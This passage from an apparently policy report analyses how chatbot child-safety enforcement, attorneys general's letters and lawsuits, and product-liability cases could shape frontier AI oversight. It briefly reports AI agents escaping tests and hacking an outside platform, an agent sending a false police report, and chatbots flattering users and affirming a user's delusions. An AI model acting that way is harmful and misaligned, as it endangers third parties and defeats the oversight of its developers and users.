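Capelouto and Gold reported that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. METR may be included only because it has useful evidence. But frontier oversight depends on outside evaluators, and a small nonprofit will find a 50-page subpoena much harder to answer than OpenAI will. Other evaluators might decide that testing models isn't worth the legal bills.

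Ferguson had earlier favored a narrow use of the FTC's powers. In June he told MLex that he would apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising to chatbots without inventing new doctrines. In December 2025 the FTC had set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI tool that people had used to write fake reviews. The agency has moved away from policing AI tools for how people might misuse them, but misuse is the concern with AI and biological weapons. The October subpoenas avoid this difficulty because they concern what the companies' own agents did.

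The FTC's interest may also last only as long as the president's. Ferguson co-chairs Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled in April 2026, because Trump had fired the Democratic commissioners the year before, and that Democratic senators questioned whether the remaining members would enforce the law independently.

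### Fewer staff, and few technologists

The FTC has not grown to match its work on AI. According to Godoy, Ferguson told a House panel in 2025 that 94 employees had left so far that year, leaving 1,221. He said the FTC could do its job with 1,100 because it was writing fewer rules. Congress then approved $383.6 million and 1,100 positions for fiscal year 2026, according to *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. The agency's staff also handle mergers, fraud and false advertising across nearly the whole economy.

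The FTC asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 positions for 2027, but AI was not the main reason for the increase. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the money for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. Some of the lawyers might work on AI cases, but none of these jobs involves testing a model.

The losses have been smaller in the parts of the agency closest to the subject. Hughes (2025) reported in *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* that the division lost four of its 48 employees between January and August 2025. On February 28, 2025, the agency dismissed around a dozen people, including some in its Office of Technology, where its technologists work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). The two lead staff on the chatbot study came from the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

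If child-safety work has built technical capacity at the FTC, it isn't visible in the budget. Some of the agency's lawyers will probably still learn from the study how AI companies make release decisions. That knowledge is useful, but it depends on a few people staying in their jobs.

### What 42 attorneys general asked for

State attorneys general began by demanding that companies stop their products from sexualizing children. On August 25, 2025, after internal Meta documents became public, 44 of them wrote to 12 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The documents showed that Meta had allowed its AI assistants to flirt and role-play romantically with children as young as eight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025). The attorneys general also warned that companies would answer for harm they knowingly caused, but their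 letter was not about frontier AI.

On December 9, a group of 42 attorneys general sent a second, much broader letter to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined sycophantic outputs as those produced by a model that single-mindedly seeks human approval. Their examples included the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but also those of a 76-year-old in New Jersey and a 35-year-old in Florida, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They argued that the companies might be breaking state laws on defective products, warnings, unfair or deceptive practices and children's privacy.

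The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published, ends with 16 demands. The table compares each with the nearest existing or proposed rule on frontier AI.

| Demand in December 2025 | Nearest frontier rule | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt policies on these outputs and train the people who rate a model's answers | None | No |
| 2. Test models before release | SB 53: assessments of catastrophic risk | Yes |
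| 3. Recall products if the company can't stop dangerous outputs | FRONTIER Act (proposed): power to suspend a model | Partly |
| 4. Show a permanent on-screen warning | None | No |
| 5. Adopt policies against manipulative design | None | No |
| 6. Separate revenue from safety decisions | OpenAI's 2025 restructuring terms | Partly |
| 7. Name executives responsible for safety and judge their performance on it | SB 53: the framework must cover internal governance | Partly |
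| 8. Allow independent audits, child-safety assessments and outside testing before release | Illinois's SB 315: yearly independent audit | Yes, on audits |
| 9. Log incidents publicly and publish response times | SB 53: incident reports to the state | Partly |
| 10. Notify users who saw harmful outputs | None | No |
| 11. Report publicly on datasets and likely weaknesses | None | No |
| 12. Release safety test results before launch | SB 53: summary with each new frontier model | Yes |
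| 13. Give employees a safe way to raise concerns | SB 53: whistleblower protection | Yes |
| 14. Block outputs that encourage children to take drugs, harm themselves or keep secrets from parents | None | No |
| 15. Publish a protocol for alerting police, parents or mental health professionals | None | No |
| 16. Adapt conversations to the user's age | None | No |

Half of the attorneys general's demands have at least a partial counterpart in frontier rules, and some go further than those rules. They wanted outside researchers to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval, whereas SB 53 only requires a company to disclose how much outsiders took part. The attorneys general also wanted a public log of incidents, while SB 53's reports go to a state office.

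Only a few of the demands are specifically about children, so by December the attorneys general had moved from child protection to something closer to general product safety. This doesn't show that they invented these measures or that frontier legislators copied them. California had enacted SB 53 ten weeks earlier, so it could have influenced the attorneys general instead.

The letter's demands, like a child-safety audit, would also not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A legislature could use the letter's methods in frontier rules, but it would have to apply them to catastrophic risks.

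The letter explains well how training can produce flattery. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. But the letter defines a "delusional" output as anything false or likely to mislead, which would include a wrong date for a battle. An engineer would probably have suggested a narrower definition for outputs that companies must log and report to every user who saw them.

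### From letters to lawsuits

The letter couldn't compel the companies to do anything. The attorneys general asked them to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026, and to arrange meetings with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Several of the attorneys general remained dissatisfied with OpenAI and sued. Florida sued in June 2026, followed by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia on October 14, and Oregon in November, according to *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026). Seven of these ten states had signed the December letter, and two of the others had signed the one in August.

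The states suing OpenAI could build on a recent success, Meta's agreement in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, fewer than the 42 who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections for different ages and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

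In the eight suits, the states allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints also cover frontier safety. The states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model release to the next with too little safety testing. They warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their user's wishes, and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

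The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Attorneys general who had started with concerns about flirtatious chatbots were now using this pledge as evidence that OpenAI had misled consumers.

These suits are the best evidence that consumer cases can include frontier concerns. The child-safety campaign had already brought these offices into conflict with OpenAI, so when OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the offices could add that to complaints they probably would have filed anyway. The suits are at an early stage, however, and a judge may accept the claims about children but dismiss those about agents. The offices could also drop the claims about agents in a settlement, in return for stronger protections for minors.

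If the suits go forward, the states can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and they might learn a lot about OpenAI's testing. None of the ten states has a full frontier law, so California, New York or Illinois could make better use of the evidence. Attorneys general often share evidence in joint investigations, though confidentiality orders from the courts may limit what they can pass on.

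The Character.AI case shows that enforcement can move too slowly to be a good defense against a catastrophe. Several states began investigating the chatbot's maker after a wrongful-death suit in 2024 and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general were asking the court to protect users' private conversations in any sale. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do, but a buyer could reverse that, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

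### Child safety and OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won frontier-safety terms from OpenAI without suing it. Both oversee how charities use their assets, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In 2025 the company wanted to make it easier to raise money by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which can pursue profit alongside a stated mission. To do this, it needed the two attorneys general not to object.

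On September 5, 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, sent OpenAI an open letter about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They wrote that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was where it needed to be on safety. They also connected the deaths to OpenAI's restructuring. They argued that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and said they intended to enforce that mission.

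Both agreed to the restructuring on October 28, on conditions that apply to much more than children:

- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
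- The committee's chair can't be a director of the corporation.

Like SB 53, these terms don't let any official stop a release, but they do let a committee stop one, and its chair doesn't sit on the board of the business that wants to sell the model. The terms also come close to the December letter's demand that companies separate revenue from safety decisions. Jennings signed that letter six weeks later, but Bonta did not.

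It is hard to say how much the deaths contributed. Both offices had been looking into OpenAI's plans since 2024, before the Raine case, and the committee had been able to delay releases since September of that year. The attorneys general mostly turned an arrangement that OpenAI could have abolished into a commitment to two state governments. But the deaths gave them a public reason to press for safety in a negotiation that was otherwise about control and money, and the resulting terms cover more than chatbots.

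Other states can't easily repeat this. The leverage came from charity law and OpenAI's unusual history, so it doesn't extend to Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI also needs less from state attorneys general now that its restructuring is complete.

### How far consumer law can reach

The FTC can act before anyone gets hurt, because federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes *or is likely to cause* substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Skeptics are therefore partly wrong that consumer-protection law needs a consumer whom a company has deceived or injured, which is their reason for doubting that it suits catastrophic risk.

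The victims don't have to be customers, either. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a company whose website let people create checks but didn't properly verify that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. The company had built a tool that made the fraud easy, though it hadn't deceived those strangers or sold them anything. A lawyer could make a similar argument about a model that helps someone attack people who have never used it.

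The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a company's tests suggest a one in a thousand chance that releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills a million people. Frontier advocates would call that risk intolerable, since the expected toll is a thousand deaths. A judge may find it odd to call an event likely when it will almost certainly not happen. The FTC argued in 2016, in a case about a medical laboratory's data security, that a small chance of a very large injury can be enough. An appeals court threw out the FTC's order in 2018 because it required reasonable security without specifying what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to make a frontier model "reasonably safe" could fail in the same way.

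Deception is easier to prove but depends on what a company has said. If OpenAI states publicly that it tests every model for help with biological weapons and then skips the tests, an attorney general has a plausible case. If the company had promised nothing, there might be no deception, so consumer law alone gives companies a reason to say less about safety. SB 53 and similar laws partly fix this by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. An attorney general in a state without a frontier law could then treat a broken commitment in a framework published under California's law as a deceptive statement, if it was likely to influence consumers. But few people read a company's policy on pathogens before choosing a chatbot, so a court might decide that the commitment was unlikely to influence them.

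Consumer law is least useful when a model never reaches consumers. A developer might use a dangerous model only for its own research, or lose the weights to a foreign spy agency. The FTC's October subpoenas test how far its authority extends to unreleased models, because some of the agents that attacked outside systems had not been released. Those agents had at least affected people outside the company. The FTC would have much weaker grounds to act if an agent had only deceived its developers.

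The other doubt is about expertise. Under SB 53, a lawyer in the California attorney general's office can easily check whether a company published its framework and reported an incident within 15 days. Showing that a company broke its own framework is much harder. If OpenAI had promised not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, the state would need biologists to judge whether the model's help was substantial. After years of chatbot cases, the state's lawyers would know how OpenAI keeps records, but they would not know how to make that judgment.

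Attorneys general can hire experts for a particular case, as they do in suits over drugs or pollution, and pool their resources. Just four people received replies to the December letter on behalf of 42 offices. The eight states that sued in October share lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Pooling lets a small state like Montana take on OpenAI, but it works best after something has gone wrong. Experts whom a state hires for a lawsuit don't usually stay to read the next model's risk assessment.

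New York chose a different arrangement. The amended RAISE Act leaves lawsuits to the attorney general but creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers and report on them every year. That office can hire staff for frontier work and keep them between cases. New York had to create it through a frontier law because the attorney general's work on chatbots had not produced such an office.

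## What the lawsuits over chatbot harm establish

Families who blame a chatbot for a death can sue without waiting for a legislature or an attorney general to act. Since 2024 their cases have made judges consider how existing product liability law applies to AI. So far the cases have led to a few rulings by trial judges and some private settlements, and a growing number of claims are unresolved. A court hearing a case about an AI catastrophe wouldn't have to follow the rulings, but it might find some of their reasoning persuasive.

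### How product liability works

Product liability lets an injured person recover money from the company that made or sold a dangerous product. A product has a design defect if its plan is flawed, so that every copy is dangerous. In California, plaintiffs can prove a design defect by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs can claim failure to warn even if the product itself is acceptable, by arguing that the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew of or could have discovered.

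Suppose a chatbot's safeguards against encouraging suicide weaken in long conversations. A family could call this a design defect, because the company could have made the chatbot end such conversations. They could also argue that the company should have warned parents. Lawyers usually bring both negligence claims, which require showing that the company was careless, and strict liability claims, which don't.

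The family must also prove that the defect caused the death, which in California means showing that it was a substantial factor. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, because they saw it as the person's independent act.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that Character Technologies had designed Character.AI to manipulate users like her son Sewell with characters that passed for real people, and even lovers.

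The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In an *Order* of May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of it proceed. She dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Conway first had to decide whether a chatbot app is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to information. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and ruled against two people who had trusted a mushroom guide, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

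Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted by Law360. On this reasoning, Garcia could sue over the company's failure to check users' ages but not simply over what a character said. This distinction is hard to apply because the alleged harm to Sewell came from the characters' words. Conway answered that he could have had those conversations only because of the alleged defects.

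The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to accept this "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' output. She left open whether AI output is speech, though people often cite her order as a ruling that it isn't.

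Free-speech advocates thought even this went too far. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, criticizes the ruling on the grounds that chatbots communicate with people in words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and says courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades.

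The part of the order about Google may matter more to frontier developers. Character.AI's founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which decided in 2021 not to release it. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the model's text. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew its former employees' company was distributing a defective product. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a judge at this stage can't consider what Google did to fix the problems after 2021.

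After a catastrophe, lawyers could use a developer's internal risk assessments in the same way. This possibility gives companies a reason to act on warnings, but also to write fewer of them down. Laws like SB 53 make it harder for large developers to avoid creating a record.

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

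### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims. Four are standard claims of defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. Two concern the death of the Raines' son Adam, one for his parents' own loss and one for claims he could have brought if he had lived.

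The remaining claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other statutes, and the Raines argue that ChatGPT's conduct violated the state's criminal ban on encouraging suicide. Besides money, they want a court order requiring age verification and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would face outside audits that SB 53 doesn't require, although they would cover only the safety of minors and suicidal users.

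In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of twice loosening ChatGPT's rules on suicide in the year before he died. This charge is more serious than carelessness, and if they prove it, they could win punitive damages.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It pointed out that its terms bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that Adam's suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The case is still pending.

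The argument about misuse is weaker than it sounds, because a company is generally responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and teenagers plainly ignore terms of service. The argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is harder for the parents to answer, because even with the transcripts they have, a jury would have to judge what he would have done without ChatGPT.

### Later suits and the link to social media

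Many of the later plaintiffs have copied the Raines' claims. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter Alice, who had confided in ChatGPT the night she died (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same seven claims as the Raines' suit. In October, the legal nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

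Other cases have little to do with suicide or children. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for her to come off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, has sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had told ChatGPT about his delusions that she was plotting against him, and it had agreed with him.

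Conway's reasoning doesn't depend on the user being a child, although the failure to check ages was one of the defects Garcia alleged. Adults now rely on the same theories, which supports the claim that child-safety work creates precedents for frontier oversight.

The reasoning came from an earlier child-safety campaign. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces it to federal lawsuits over social media addiction, in which plaintiffs challenged endless scrolling, notifications and missing parental controls rather than particular posts. The platforms replied that they were services, not products. Garcia's lawyers applied the plaintiffs' approach to a chatbot. In 2026, social media companies lost cases in New Mexico and California over harm to young people, so AI companies have reason to worry about going to trial.

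### What binds other courts

None of these results binds judges in later cases. A jury's verdict binds only the parties. Conway's order doesn't bind even other judges in her district, and a California judge in a case like the Raines' can ignore it. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only that they would add up to a valid claim if Garcia could prove them.

A decision by the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama on whether chatbot output is speech would have bound federal trial judges in all three states. But a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case is over. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to allow an early appeal, partly because early decisions about a new technology can shape the law that follows. The case settled before any appeals court ruled. In the Raines'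 case, a published decision by California's Court of Appeal would bind every trial judge in the state.

A settlement sets no precedent, because no court decides who was right. Companies can therefore pay to avoid a bad ruling, and they have the most reason to do so in the cases they expect to lose.

A lawsuit can still uncover documents before it settles. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand the other's internal records and question witnesses under oath. These records often stay confidential, and settling early can spare a company from producing them. But plaintiffs can insist on publication as part of a settlement. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry opened millions of pages to the public.

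Garcia's lawsuit gave legislators a record to work from, because she attached her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's order to her written testimony to the Senate. But companies can limit such records. Garcia (2025) told the legislators that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

The most useful documents for frontier oversight would show how a company tests its models and decides to release them. The Raines accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests, so their lawyers have grounds to request such records. They would have much less reason to ask how OpenAI tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons, and a judge might refuse that request.

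### From one death to a mass disaster

A duty to test a product and warn of its dangers would carry over most easily to catastrophic risk. If courts decide that a chatbot's maker must look for foreseeable harm before release, nothing in that rule limits it to harm to the user. Product liability has long protected bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes.

A company's safety promises could also create legal duties. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a man who says ChatGPT harmed him, adds a claim of "negligent undertaking", under which someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A frontier developer that promises to screen its models for dangerous biological knowledge has arguably taken on such a task. Victims would normally still have to show that the developer's carelessness increased the danger or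 that someone had relied on the promise.

Conway's distinction between defects and ideas would be hard to apply in a case about weapons. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, the information is the danger, and the developer could compare the model to the mushroom guide. Victims would have to blame a design defect, such as an easily bypassed safeguard. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is a simpler case because it has acted, not just expressed an idea. The reasoning in Garcia's case may therefore be more useful against loss of control than against misuse.

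Misuse raises a further problem because someone else committed the crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a product and an injury unless the maker could have foreseen it. AI companies would have trouble claiming they couldn't foresee a biological attack, since they publish assessments of that risk. But foreseeability is not always enough. In 1997 a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it *intended* to help criminals. No AI company would concede that. The Adams case could become an important test because it concerns whether OpenAI owes anything to a person killed by one of its users.

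Proving causation could be easier than in a suicide case if the company has logs of the attacker's conversations. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the model gave help that mattered and that the attacker couldn't easily have found elsewhere. If the attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no logs.

A more basic difficulty is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer can pay for. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $500 million. A company that cares only about money would spend at most $500 million on preventing the disaster, even though society would gain from spending up to $10 billion.

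Insurance could normally narrow this gap, because insurers would charge careless companies more. But Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies can also run out of money well before a catastrophe, as Character Technologies did.

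Even a defendant that can pay does so only afterward, and after a permanent loss of control there may be no working court.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to try to use consumer law before a catastrophe instead. They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, the same statute the Raines had used. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, whose office helped lead the December 2025 letter on chatbots when he was New Jersey's attorney general. At least one organization and one prominent lawyer have therefore moved from working on harm to children to working on catastrophic risk.

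The four nonprofits suing OpenAI and four other companies are seeking a court order, without damages, that would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of November 12 (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). The order would also prohibit using AI systems to direct research on more capable AI. Attorneys general have asked for similar measures in their own suits against OpenAI. Florida wants outside oversight of new models, and the eight states that sued in October want a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

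Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI build ever more capable versions of itself;
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in general;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
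- releasing models that their makers could lose control of.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a very old legal category for activities that endanger the health or comfort of a whole community. They rely heavily on executives' own statements, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite incidents that have already happened. After OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked an outside platform in July, they say, companies began investigating thousands of similar incidents, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

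California's courts have been fairly open to public nuisance claims about products. In 2017 an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits can argue that AI companies have described their products' dangers far more openly than the paint makers did. But the paint had already contaminated houses across the state, whereas most of the harm in the nonprofits' case has not happened yet.

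The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). This argument has some promise because California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending served the association's existing mission and wasn't a cost of the lawsuit.

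The plaintiffs must then identify what makes each practice unlawful or unfair. This is easiest for hacking, which is already a crime. But California's main computer-crime statute applies to people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and OpenAI didn't discover the July attack until days afterward. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so for that practice the plaintiffs rely on the vaguer ideas of nuisance and unfairness.

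The companies can also cite SB 53 to argue that the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to require disclosure instead of stopping development. Under California precedent, a statute blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct, and SB 53 doesn't obviously do either. Still, a judge may hesitate to order something much stricter than legislators were willing to pass.

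The requested order may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. Under this law, California judges can refuse orders that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI surely would. Someone would have to measure whether each new model was "more capable" than the old ones. The order would bind five American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs mistake an incomplete understanding of AI for an inability to control it.

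The companies also face legal pressure not to slow down together. In September, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A joint slowdown would be legally safer for companies under a court order or a statute than under a private agreement.

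A judge who won't freeze the industry could still order something narrower, such as stronger barriers around agents during tests. If the nonprofits get past a motion to dismiss, they can also demand the companies' internal records on escaped agents, which the families' lawyers have had little reason to ask for.

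## Do company concessions on minors relieve the pressure for regulation?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT before there was a ruling in the Raines' case, announcing parental controls a week after they sued. By the end of October 2025, Meta and Character.AI had announced restrictions of their own.

Company concessions on minors might relieve the pressure for regulation, as Leicht predicts narrow fixes will. If so, bills would probably stall or shrink after companies act, and legislators would cite the new features as a reason. Or the concessions might set a minimum for later laws. Later bills would then probably require the same features, companies would stop objecting to them, and debate would move on to what else the law should require.

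### What the companies changed, and when

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and get an alert if ChatGPT detected that the teenager was in acute distress. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described such moves as "a possible bid to ward off federal regulation". On September 16, hours before Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, Sam Altman promised a system that would estimate users' ages. OpenAI launched the parental controls at the end of that month and age prediction in January 2026.

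Age prediction also had a commercial use, because a company that can tell adults from children can relax its rules for adults. In mid-October, just after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Altman said ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, called the announcement dangerous in a press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

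According to the advocacy group Demand Progress, Reuters reported employees' warnings that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for Meta's chatbots. When Meta's rules on role-play with children leaked in August 2025, state attorneys general and Senator Brian Schatz responded with letters. Meta announced parental controls on October 17. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

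Character.AI made the most drastic change. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, although they could still use other features. Several families had already sued, and the day before the announcement, Senator Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

| Concession | What came shortly before | What lawmakers did later |
|---|---|---|
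| OpenAI: parental controls and age prediction | The Raines' suit; the Senate hearing | California required parental controls and age checks, and added risk assessments and audits |
| Meta: parental controls for AI characters | The leaked rules; the attorneys general's letter | Schatz and Ted Cruz proposed mandatory "family accounts" |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | Several suits; the GUARD Act | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 |

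The timing suggests that lawsuits and bad publicity influenced the companies more than any single bill did. Character.AI is unlikely to have planned its change overnight in response to the GUARD Act, though it may have known the bill was coming.

### Do the changes work?

There is little independent evidence on how well companies' safeguards for minors work. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. The next month, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford reported that leading chatbots had become better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide but still missed warning signs in longer conversations. Longer conversations matter most because Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer both talked to chatbots for months.

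Age prediction could fix part of the problem Fowler found, since it doesn't depend on a parent. If it guesses the age correctly, it should put a teenager who opens a new account back under the restrictions. But neither Fowler nor Common Sense Media measured whether fewer teenagers come to harm, which would take a long study of many users.

Companies can also easily withdraw or neglect voluntary features. The June 2026 version of Adam's Law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, would have required companies to test every year whether parents and children could find and use parental controls, and to tell a parent promptly if a child turned one off. A company that wants credit for having parental controls has less reason to find out how many families use them.

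### Rival ballot measures

California is the best place to see how concessions affect later law, because OpenAI tried to write the law there itself. Citizens in the state can put a proposed law to a vote by collecting enough signatures. A week after the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

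OpenAI then filed a competing initiative that "largely reflected existing law" (CalMatters, 2026), while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each initiative included a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure by making its own more popular, without persuading anyone to vote against child safety.

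On January 9, 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the merged text, listed its main requirements:

- age assurance, meaning technology that distinguishes children from adults;
- safeguards against content that promotes self-harm, eating disorders, violence or sexual acts;
- a ban on making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them;
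- parental controls, with alerts if a child shows signs of self-harm;
- yearly risk assessments, and independent audits that go to the state attorney general.

OpenAI accepted far more than its first initiative would have required. In return, Common Sense Media gave up families' right to sue, which its original measure had included. Only the attorney general could enforce the new measure, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

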